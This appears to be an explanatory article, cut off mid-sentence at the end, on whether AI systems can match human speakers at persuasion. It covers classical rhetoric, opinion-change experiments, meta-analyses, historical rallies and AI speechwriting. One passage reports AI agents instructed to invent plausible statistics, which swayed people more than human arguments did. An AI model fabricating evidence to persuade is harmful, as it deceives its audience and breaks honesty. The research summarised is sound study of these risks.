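# Can AI systems match human public speakers at persuasion?

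## What public speaking involves and what AI brings to it

Public speaking is the practice of addressing an audience aloud, usually to inform it, to persuade it or to mark an occasion. Rhetoric is the skill of persuading an audience through the choice, order, wording and delivery of what a speaker says. People have taught it since Greek antiquity, when citizens argued in law courts and assemblies. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft speeches, argue with people in writing, talk in synthetic voices and appear on screen with synthetic faces. In typed conversation, they already change more minds than expert human persuaders. It is harder to tell whether they can match a good speaker in front of an audience, because public speaking draws on several abilities and a system may have some of them without the others.

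### The parts of a speech

Roman teachers divided a speaker's work into five parts, which the orator Cicero defined in *De Inventione*. The speaker finds true or plausible points that make the case seem probable (invention), puts them in order (arrangement), fits words and sentences to them (style), keeps the points and words in mind (memory), and controls voice and body to suit the subject and the language (delivery). The website Biblical Performance Criticism reproduces the passage in *Cicero on the Five Divisions of Oratory* (2011).

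The Roman teacher Quintilian reported in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) that most authorities divided oratory into five parts: invention, arrangement, expression, memory and delivery. A few left out memory and delivery, arguing that they come from nature rather than art. Quintilian dismissed that view, but it matters for AI because a machine might learn delivery if it is an art with rules, and may only imitate it if it is a natural ability of a living body.

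An invented passage shows the parts at work. A paramedic is addressing a town council that plans to close the local ambulance station:

> I have driven an ambulance in this valley for nineteen years, and last spring I backed the cuts to my own budget. In January I knelt on a kitchen floor with a man called Tom, and his daughter held the torch while we waited for a second crew. Under your plan that crew will come from the city, which takes thirty-one minutes. It takes nine from this station.

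Invention here is the choice of response times over other topics, such as the station's history or its jobs. Arrangement is the placing of the figures last, so that the councillors hear them with Tom in mind. Style is the use of two final sentences without verbs, which sets the numbers side by side. Memory lets the paramedic look at the councillors instead of a page, and delivery includes the pause before "nine".

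Aristotle divided the subject differently in *Rhetoric*. He defined rhetoric as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion", and held that the speech itself can persuade through the speaker's character, the hearers' emotions and the argument. The paramedic uses the nineteen years to establish character, the kitchen floor to stir emotion and the two numbers to support the argument.

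Character, or *ethos*, persuades by making the speaker credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the speaker must display practical intelligence, virtue and good will. Hearers may suspect the aims of a speaker who is only clever, and a clever and decent speaker who doesn't care about them might withhold the best advice. The paramedic's remark about the budget addresses that suspicion. Aristotle thought character mattered most where certainty is impossible and opinions divide, and he wanted the speech itself to establish it, regardless of what the audience thought of the speaker beforehand.

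Aristotle's method for arousing emotion, or *pathos*, starts from definitions. He defines anger, for example, as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry audience shows that somebody slighted them, or people close to them, and had no right to do so. The speaker can do this without leaving the subject. Argument, or *logos*, starts from something the audience already accepts and shows that the speaker's conclusion follows from it. Aristotle called this kind of deduction an enthymeme. The speaker can leave part of it unsaid. The paramedic never mentions that people die when ambulances are slow, because the councillors already believe it.

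Researchers still grade speeches on the three means of persuasion, though they sometimes define them differently. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) scores prepared debate material from 0 to 2, and its codebook rates *ethos* low when the cited source is unreliable and a reader cannot find it. An AI system could score well on that measure by citing good sources, even if an audience did not trust the system itself.

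Persuasion also differs from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject, while manipulation uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* groups the competing accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

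### Four speaking situations

In a prepared speech to a crowd, the speaker composes the text beforehand and talks with little interruption. Listeners can laugh, clap or leave, but they cannot ask what a sentence meant. In a debate, the speaker also faces an opponent and has limited time to answer arguments raised minutes earlier, while an audience or a panel decides who did better. An advocate before judges, as in an appeal court, addresses a few trained listeners who know the rules, interrupt with questions and must justify their decision. In a one-to-one appeal, such as a fundraiser's conversation with a possible donor, the listener responds throughout, and the persuader can find out what matters to that person.

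Aristotle observed in the third book of the *Rhetoric* that these situations call for different kinds of speaking. He compared addressing an assembly to painting stage scenery, because a bigger crowd stands further away and fine detail is wasted on it. Speeches in a law court need more finish, and speeches to a single judge need the most, since one person can take in the whole case and tell what is relevant. A strong voice matters most in speeches that need the least finish, which Aristotle said is why the same speakers do not excel in every branch of oratory.

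Aristotle drew a similar line between writing and speaking. He observed that the work of professional speech-writers sounded thin in a real contest, while orators' speeches looked amateurish on the page. A run such as "I came to him; I met him; I besought him" needs a voice that changes from phrase to phrase, and looks silly without that delivery. Quintilian disagreed, arguing in *Institutio Oratoria* that writing well and speaking well are the same thing, and that a written speech is only the record of a spoken one. Yet he also said he would cut a speech for a jury of wise men, which implies that the audience changes the text. The disagreement matters for AI systems because their strongest results so far are in writing. If Aristotle was right, those results may be weak evidence of how well AI systems would persuade as speakers.

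A recent experiment gives some support to the idea that skill is specific to the task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked 56 elite debaters to change strangers' minds about British policy in typed chats. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had competed for almost nine years on average. They helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. On a scale from 0 to 100, they moved participants' agreement 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The researchers also tested 87 members of the public, roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had entered a tournament using the same kind of chat. This group's effect was 7.2 points.

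The gap is about one point, and the margins of error overlap. The debaters had trained for a different contest, while the tournament players had practised this one for about three hours, twice as long as the debaters. Another possible explanation is that typed chat leaves little room for great human skill to show. Either way, success in one kind of contest was a poor guide to results in another.

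### The AI systems

Language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text. In the classical scheme, they can handle invention, arrangement and style. Memory is hardly an obstacle, since a program can read out its own text. Delivery requires other equipment, unless a person performs the speech.

Speech models take in or produce spoken language. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) describes two designs. In a cascaded system, one program turns the listener's speech into text, a language model writes the reply and a third program reads it aloud. The text records only words, so it leaves out much of the listener's tone and hesitation. Speech-to-speech systems keep more of that information because they work directly from sound to sound. Companies such as OpenAI offer speech models to outside developers. *Neither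 Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026), a paper on judging when such a model should talk, cites OpenAI's documentation for gpt-realtime-2.

Some speech models are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen while they talk. This lets a system stop when somebody interrupts, or murmur "mm-hm" while the other person continues. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) counts more than a dozen systems described as full-duplex, but their abilities vary widely. It finds that they keep to the patterns of interaction that developers train and test them on, even where their design would allow more. Listening while talking matters most in debate, before judges and in one-to-one appeals. It also has some use with a crowd, because a speaker needs to hear laughter to avoid talking over it.

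An avatar adds a computer-generated face or figure on a screen. A developer can produce the voice first and then animate the lips to match, but newer work generates speech and facial movement together. *RUBATO* (2026), a paper on speech models that reason during conversation, cites one such system from the same year. A humanoid robot has a physical body, typically with a head, a torso and arms, and unlike an avatar it can stand in the same room as its audience. A language or speech model can supply its words while motors produce its gestures. Avatars and robots both have embodiment, meaning a body through which to express something.

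### What "comparable" can mean

An AI speaker might match a human one in judges' scores, in how many people's minds it changes, or in how many people it persuades to act. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others.

The easiest way to measure persuasiveness is to ask people which of two speakers is more persuasive, but their answers vary a great deal. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers compared 22 persuaders in pairs. Their agreement was 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The overall ranking was still stable, so a large panel can rank speakers even though a single judgment is unreliable.

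High ratings for persuasiveness are also an imperfect sign that a message changed minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between rated effectiveness and attitude. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* explains that critics question what even this figure shows, because a link across individuals need not hold across messages. People who already like a charity, for instance, may praise its advertisement and report warm feelings about the charity even though the advertisement changed nothing. The same paper also cites contrary evidence, including a study in which the anti-vaping advertisements that viewers rated as more persuasive did more to lower their susceptibility to vaping much later.

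Researchers avoid this problem by measuring opinions before and after a speech or conversation and comparing the shift with that of a control group. Aristotle's standard was similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that rhetoric aims at a judgement in the hearer, such as a juror's view of a past event, rather than at an action.

Campaigners and fundraisers need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, and measured both support for the petition and signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, which is practically zero. A second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information about the issue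 was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for gaining signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The opinion gains came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on a larger body of research, 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found instead that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition experiments compared few conditions, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The experiments are a good reason to measure action directly, but they are weaker evidence that opinion and action are unrelated.

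### Levels of human skill

Any comparison also depends on which human the AI system faces. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a rough scale with four levels: the median person, the median professional doing their own job (such as a salesperson selling), the best human at a given task, and performance that no human reaches. Linch's examples of the best humans are specific to a setting: Bill Clinton for political discussion in person, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, and Donald Trump for television appearances and tweets. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional, lower than the experiments suggest, because of doubts about its influence outside them.

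The typed-chat experiments offer approximate counterparts to the lower rungs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 132 ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations moved it by 6.9, and the debaters moved it by 9.7 after coaching. The top rung is harder to match, because the four world champions among the debaters had won their titles at spoken debate, not at typing to strangers. The researchers add that experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that a speaker's standing and physical empathy may matter more in a courtroom or a face-to-face negotiation than in typed chat.

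## How persuasion is measured and what skilled human speakers achieve

Most experiments on AI persuasion compare participants' changes of opinion with those in a control group. Other studies count votes, collect ratings, rank speakers or record what listeners do. On several of these measures, famous orators look less persuasive than their reputations suggest.

### Opinions before and after

The British chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual design. Participants first answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned each participant either to a persuader or to an AI model that chatted about a neutral topic. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions.

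People who choose to hear a speech differ from people who stay at home. They may be more interested in the subject or already half convinced. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The neutral chat is an active control, which gives the comparison group a similar experience without any attempt to persuade. Without it, a researcher could not separate the effect of the persuader's case from the effect of typing to somebody for 15 minutes.

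The calculation is a subtraction:

> persuasive effect = adjusted mean of the treated group − adjusted mean of the control group

The treated group consists of the people who met the persuader. An adjusted mean is a group's average rating afterwards, corrected for where the group started. In its simplest version:

> adjusted mean = mean after − *b* × (group's mean before − everyone's mean before)

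Here *b* is the number of points by which second ratings tend to rise for each extra point in the first rating.

Suppose a councillor speaks in favour of a new tram line. Half of 400 residents hear the speech, and the other half hear a talk about gardening. Before the talks, the average rating of all 400 is 50, and *b* is 0.8.

| Group | Before | After | Raw change | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
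| Tram speech | 52 | 60 | +8 | 60 − 0.8 × 2 = 58.4 |
| Gardening talk | 48 | 53 | +5 | 53 + 0.8 × 2 = 54.6 |

The speech moved opinion by 58.4 − 54.6 = 3.8 points. A researcher who tested only the people who heard it would report a change of 8 points, more than twice as much. But the gardening audience's rating also rose, by 5 points, though it heard nothing about trams. Perhaps a bus strike began that week, or the first questionnaire made people think about the subject. Comparing only the final ratings, 60 and 53, gives 7 points, which is also too high because the people who heard the speech already liked trams more. Subtracting the gardening audience's rise from the speech audience's gives 8 − 5 = 3 points. This is closer, but it assumes that the original four-point gap would have lasted in full, and people with high first ratings usually drift back a little toward the average.

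Raw changes in ratings are even more misleading when researchers study only opponents of a policy. Some opponents give an unusually low first rating because they misread the question or are in a bad mood, then give a more typical one the next time. This raises the group's average even if nobody was persuaded. The average in a control group of opponents rises for the same reason, so subtracting its change removes the error.

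Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay to the end. If listeners who dislike the speaker leave before the second questionnaire, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the British experiments, between 3.5 and 5 percent of matched participants gave no final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between conditions. The main results held under a calculation that allows for the least favourable pattern of dropout. Dropout was much higher in the advertising experiments described in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), where on average 42 percent of those who started a survey did not finish it. The researchers found no sign that campaign advertisements drove away more viewers than the car insurance advertisement used as a control.

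### Errors that a control group does not remove

Some participants click through a survey without reading it. Their random answers pull the averages of the treatment and control groups together, which usually makes a persuader look weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement check that GPT-4 graded. Coppock and colleagues asked viewers whether they had just seen a campaign advertisement. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, 91 to 96 percent of those who had seen one said yes, compared with 2 to 4 percent of the control group.

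Other participants pay attention and try to help by giving the answers they think the researchers want. A control group given a neutral chat does not correct for this, because the chat offers no conclusion to agree with. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, reduced the problem by hiding the link between the persuasion and the questions. Canvassers in Miami spoke to voters at their doors about transgender people. The voters separately received what looked like a general university opinion survey, and only a few of its many questions concerned transgender people. The researchers checked the answers for signs of suspicion and found none.

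Paying participants creates another difficulty, because outside a study a speaker has to get people's attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and their persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If a speech moves its listeners by 4 points but only one person in ten listens, it moves average opinion in the population by 0.4 points. The researchers point out that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each person. A modestly persuasive speaker with a large audience can therefore change opinion more than a very persuasive speaker with a small one.

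Most studies also take the second rating within minutes, before listeners have had time to forget the argument or hear an opposing one. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again months later, most of the effect had disappeared. Immediate ratings are still useful for comparing two persuaders under the same conditions, but they overstate how much either will have changed opinions by polling day.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make the broader criticism that experiments usually treat a chatbot as one fixed stimulus, although every conversation takes its own course and each listener has different ideas about what the machine is. They studied transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that argued with people about conspiracy theories those people believed. Some participants resisted because they thought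 the chatbot was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." If an experiment records only ratings, researchers might credit good arguments with an effect that came from deference to a machine. This is a serious objection to claims about why people changed their minds, but a weaker one to claims about how much they changed on average, since random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect whatever its cause.

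### Audience votes, rankings and AI judges

Organisers of public debates often poll the audience before and after, and declare the side that gained more votes the winner. The method is quick and measures opinions rather than impressions of the speakers. However, it has no control group and records only net changes. If each speaker converts 20 people, the totals stay the same and neither appears to have persuaded anyone. A side that starts with 80 percent of the vote can gain at most 20 points, while its opponent can gain 80. Audience members who know the rule can also cheat by voting against their own side at first and then switching to it. A debate vote can show who did better in one room, but the change in votes can't be compared with an effect measured in a controlled experiment.

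Ratings of a speech's quality are even easier to collect, but they correspond only loosely to real changes of attitude. Researchers can make them more consistent by showing people two speeches at a time and asking which is more persuasive, since choosing is easier than giving a score. The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn these choices into a ranking. It gives each speaker a strength *s* and sets the chance that A beats B at *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>), so a speaker with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with a speaker of strength 1. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. The resulting scale has no point that represents zero persuasion, so one of ten speeches can rank first even if none of them convinced anyone.

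AI developers sometimes express a result as a percentile, the share of human writers whose texts are less persuasive than the model's. The percentile means little unless the reader knows who those writers are, because a forum commenter at the 90th percentile may be less persuasive than the average speechwriter. A percentile can also make a small difference look large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that people within the same class of persuader differed in their true effects by a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 0.7 points on the 100-point scale. On that estimate, a persuader who is better than 84 percent of their peers moves opinion less than one point further than the average peer.

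Language models can also act as judges, scoring speeches or choosing between them. They read far faster than a human panel, and developers can use them to compare drafts. But an AI judge has no opinion on the topic for the speech to change, and it may favour length, polish or prose like its own. Its scores are evidence of persuasion only where somebody has shown that they predict changes in human listeners. AI is more reliable on narrow tasks that people can check. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out the factual claims in each persuader's messages and verify them by searching the web.

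### Observed behaviour

Actions are harder to fake than answers because they require more of people. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The outcome was the percentage donated, so an effect of one percentage point equals one extra penny per person on average. The percentage rises both when more people donate and when donors give more.

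Donating also has limits as a test of persuasion. A pound is a small sum, so people may give it without thinking any better of the charity. Others may fully agree with the appeal but keep the pound because they need it. Voting has much higher stakes, but the ballot is secret, so researchers usually have to work with district totals. They can see that a district's vote changed, but not whether the people who heard the speech changed their votes.

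### What the pooled AI experiments found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 distinct records, but only seven studies met the criteria. Those studies included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons of language models with humans.

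The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a correction for small samples. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of five points.

The pooled result was a *g* of 0.02 in favour of AI (95 percent confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). On the same illustrative scale, that is half a point, and the interval runs from about one point in favour of humans to two in favour of AI. The figure compares AI with humans, not with a control group, so it would also be near zero if neither had persuaded anybody.

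Results varied around this average, and about 76 percent of the variation was more than chance would explain, which suggests that AI did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the topic or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the differences. None made a statistically reliable difference alone, but together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI's performance relative to humans was 0.49 higher in conversations than in single messages, and 0.22 higher on health than on politics.

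The same analysis also ranks GPT-3 models above the newer GPT-4, again by 0.22, which is unlikely to reflect their actual ability. The researchers warn of overfitting, which happens when a statistical model is so flexible that it fits chance patterns in the data. Theirs estimated six numbers from 12 results. The effects of model, format and topic are also hard to separate. Every GPT-3 experiment used single messages, and every experiment with Anthropic's Claude models used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. An advantage for conversation is plausible, but these studies cannot confirm it.

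The meta-analysis also covers only older systems, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 3.7, and more than half of its comparisons tested a single written message. The chat experiments of 2025 and 2026 used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the larger AI advantage they found does not contradict the meta-analysis.

An automated meta-analysis gave a different answer. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that searches for studies, extracts the numbers and pools them. It found a *g* of 0.143 in favour of AI from eight studies, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and even more variation between results. They gave it a looser question, which allowed comparisons with any message that a language model had not written. The system also included a study of which messages people preferred, which the original meta-analysis's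 lead author judged irrelevant to persuasion.

Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two results as similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is larger than either estimate, so two results can count as similar even if one shows no difference and the other shows a small AI advantage. The two intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093. With so few studies, whether AI appears to match humans or beat them can depend on which studies are included.

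### Speeches to crowds

Adolf Hitler's speeches are an obvious test of what a famous orator can do. His party won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and more than 37 percent in July 1932. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, asked whether the Nazi vote grew faster in the places he visited.

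Hitler tended to speak in populous areas and, once he began to campaign by plane, near airfields. So Selb and Munzert calculated how likely each county was to receive a visit, and paired visited counties with unvisited ones of similar likelihood. They counted a county as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of an event. They left out counties whose centre was ten to twenty kilometres away, because residents might have travelled to the rally or heard about it from friends. Then they compared the change in the Nazi vote in visited and unvisited counties, much like the comparison of two audiences in the tram example.

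Most of the differences were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate, and hardly any were reliably different from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was negative. Crowds ranged from 400 people in a gym to about 100,000 at a sports field, but larger events were not clearly more effective. Repeated visits did not help either. The strongest effect was on turnout in 1930, which was 2.4 points lower where Hitler had appeared. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists, and Selb and Munzert suggest that Nazi violence around the events kept opponents at home.

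The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and did not take part, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. Hitler lost, but he gained one to two percentage points in areas where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*.

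William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for US president in 1896, had an effect of about the same size. He toured the country by train while his Republican opponent campaigned from his own front porch. In *Populist Persuasion in Electoral Campaigns*, Buggle and Vlachos compared changes within counties and between neighbouring ones, and found that a visit raised Bryan's vote share by about one percentage point on average. Hitler's opponent in April 1932 didn't tour either. A speaker's effect on votes may be visible mainly when no opponent is also touring the country to respond.

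Televised debates give voters both sides at once. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, studied 56 debates and found no effect on vote choice. They used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries that asked the same people before the election how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted. If a debate had pushed some viewers left and others right, people interviewed before it would have been more likely than those interviewed after it to vote differently from their stated intention, so cancelling effects are unlikely to explain the result. Le Pennec and Pons estimate that 17 to 29 percent of voters made up their minds in the last two months before the election, so there were voters available to persuade.

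Speeches can have larger effects on effort. In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, D'Adda and colleagues (2021) hired workers for a mail-sorting task and randomly varied the motivational speech they heard. A charismatic version raised output by about 17 percent compared with a standard version, roughly as much as strong financial incentives did. In laboratory games where players could pay into a common pot, speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19 percent, although the effect depended on the social setting.

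The workplace result may be fragile. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes a replication with 118 participants that used video in place of a live speaker. Financial rewards again raised performance, but the charismatic speech did not. The video or the new setting might explain the failure, as might chance, since a sample of that size can easily miss a real effect.

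### Canvassers and advertisements

The strongest evidence that a human speaker can durably change minds comes from conversations on doorsteps. In the Miami experiment, 56 canvassers, some of them transgender, spoke with voters for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to use that memory to imagine a transgender person's experience. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead.

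The recycling conversation also helped because many people do not answer the door, and those who do may differ from the rest. Since canvassers knocked on doors for both topics, Broockman and Kalla could compare the two groups using only the 501 people who answered. The conversation about transgender people raised positive feeling by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale for rating how warmly people feel towards a group. Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians had risen by less than that, 8.5 points, between 1998 and 2012. The treated voters were still more accepting after three months.

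Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the treated and control groups reported similar support for a law against discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the control group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. Treated voters were then 0.36 points more supportive than the control group on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers next showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. Three months after the conversations, the advertisement's effect had disappeared and treated voters were still more supportive. These results call for some caution because the difference appeared only after the researchers changed the question, though they had registered their reasoning before running the survey with the new wording.

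The voters were also an unusual group. Of the 68,378 registered voters the researchers wrote to, 1,825 completed the first survey, and fewer than a third of those came to the door. First-time and experienced canvassers were both effective, which suggests that the form of the conversation mattered more than rare personal talent. *Science* had earlier published an article reporting similar success for canvassing on same-sex marriage but retracted it, so the Miami study was important as independent evidence that the approach could work.

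Advertisements involve less contact and persuade less. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 professionally made advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Viewers answered straight after watching, before any effect had time to fade.

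Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect conceals a few advertisements that work very well on the right people, as many campaign professionals would argue. Attacks and promotions had similar effects, as did advertisements from candidates and from outside groups, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Results from individual experiments ranged from almost −0.5 to +0.43 on the five-point scale, about the range expected from noise in samples of one or two thousand. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four dramatic findings and might have developed theories to explain them.

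In a field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect when they measured how advertisements with more than 1.1 million total views affected the Democratic vote in each precinct. They describe a growing consensus that political persuasion often achieves little in general elections and fades quickly, citing a later paper by Kalla and Broockman among other work. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. The Miami canvassers probably had an easier task because they were discussing a subject that many people had thought little about.

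### Changing minds or gathering supporters

The idea that campaigns mainly activate the leanings people already have began with the findings of Paul Lazarsfeld's survey of voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Selb and Munzert recount that Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had seen the apparent power of Nazi propaganda, was worried that a campaign could manipulate the public at will and had set out to show that it could.

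Some of the evidence on speeches fits that account. The workers who sorted more mail after a charismatic speech had already accepted the job and did not need convincing that it was worth doing. The extra signatures in the petition experiments also came mainly from existing supporters. A rally can also raise money, recruit members and make a party look energetic, and these effects may not show up in the local vote. But the Nazi case does not directly support the mobilising account either. Selb and Munzert found that local party organisation grew no faster in the years after a visit than it did elsewhere.

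A speech can persuade some of its listeners and still barely change a county's vote. Hitler's average audience was about 15,000. In a city with 200,000 eligible voters, winning over a tenth of that crowd would add 1,500 votes, or 0.75 percentage points, and most of Selb and Munzert's estimates are too uncertain to rule out a change of that size. Any such effect should be larger in small counties, where a crowd is a larger share of the electorate, but they found no notable difference between small and large counties. A simpler explanation for the small effects is that many people came because they already agreed with him. The best evidence that speeches can change votes comes from Bryan's tour. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Campaign Speeches*, Buggle and Vlachos attribute his extra votes to persuasion.

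None of these studies measured the opinions of individual people in a famous orator's crowd, so the question remains partly open. On balance, the evidence suggests that great orators convert few opponents on any one occasion and that much of their power lies in attracting and energising people who lean their way. Experiments that pay people to listen cannot test that power. An AI system might persuade as large a share of its listeners as Bryan did and still be unable to attract a large audience.

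## Writing a speech

Speakers find, order and word their arguments before they speak, and a language model can attempt all three. By late 2023, a model could write short political messages that moved opinion at least as much as messages written by professional consultants. It is less clear whether models can write a whole speech that well, because nobody seems to have run a good blind test.

### From a brief to a draft

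A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the instructions and the text so far, and software picks one of the likelier ones. Naming the audience in the instructions changes these probabilities, so a speech requested for retired miners is more likely to mention pit closures than share prices. A human speechwriter would ask who will be in the room and what the speaker has done that bears on the subject, but with a model, someone usually has to include this information in the instructions.

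To revise a draft, the user gives it back to the model with a complaint, such as "the cost comes too late", and the model writes a new version. A developer can also generate many drafts and keep one. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this for r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their system, described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model then chose one through a knockout tournament. Extra drafts are easy to generate, but the draft the judging model prefers may not be the one that would persuade the reader.

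### One argument for two audiences

Suppose a campaigner wants a lower speed limit outside a school. An invented plain version of the argument might run:

> The council should cut the limit outside Mill Road school from 30 to 20 miles an hour. A car needs about 23 metres to stop at 30, and about 12 at 20. The new limit would cover 600 metres and add about 22 seconds to a journey.

For a meeting of parents, it could become:

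> You know that kerb. At twenty to nine you're standing on it, holding a child's hand. A driver doing 30 who sees a child step out needs 23 metres to stop, which is the distance from the school gate to the postbox. At 20, the driver needs 12 metres.

For drivers at a delivery firm:

> Nobody in this room wants to be the driver who couldn't stop. At 30 you need at least 23 metres to stop, and at 20 about half that. I know you're paid by the drop, and the slow stretch adds 22 seconds to each trip. Over ten trips a day, that's less than four minutes. The rest of Mill Road stays at 30.

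The two versions use almost the same stopping distances but differ in invention, the choice of arguments. The parents' version drops the delay, while the drivers' version dwells on it to answer a likely objection before anybody raises it, a technique called prolepsis. The arrangement also differs. The parents' version starts with a scene, so that the distances measure the danger to a child they can picture. The drivers' version starts with a fear they share with the speaker and ends with a concession. In style, the postbox helps the parents visualise a number, an effect Greek teachers called *enargeia*, or vividness. The parents' version is also an enthymeme, since the speaker never says what happens to a child 15 metres from the car. The remark about being paid by the drop shows good will, which is part of Aristotle's account of character.

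A model could make most of these changes from a one-line description of each audience. But somebody has to mention the postbox in the brief, because the model otherwise has no information about it and may invent one.

### Where drafts fall short

Invented details can make a speech more persuasive, but they are dangerous because somebody in the room may know the truth. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which AI agents were instructed to make up plausible statistics. In personalised debates, the agents shifted people's positions significantly more than standard human arguments did. A speechwriter who keeps whichever draft tests best might therefore choose one that contains false claims.

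Models also have no personal experiences to describe. A model can write "a mother stopped me at the gate last week" only if the speaker provides the anecdote or the model invents it. The paramedic's speech about the ambulance station depended on details like this, which revision alone could not honestly add.

The drafts also tend to sound alike. *ChatGPT for President!* (2025) compared eight speeches by French and Italian politicians with eight texts that ChatGPT generated in February 2024 by continuing the politicians' opening lines, and reported that the generated texts were more uniform. A much larger and newer study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating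 of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had played any part.

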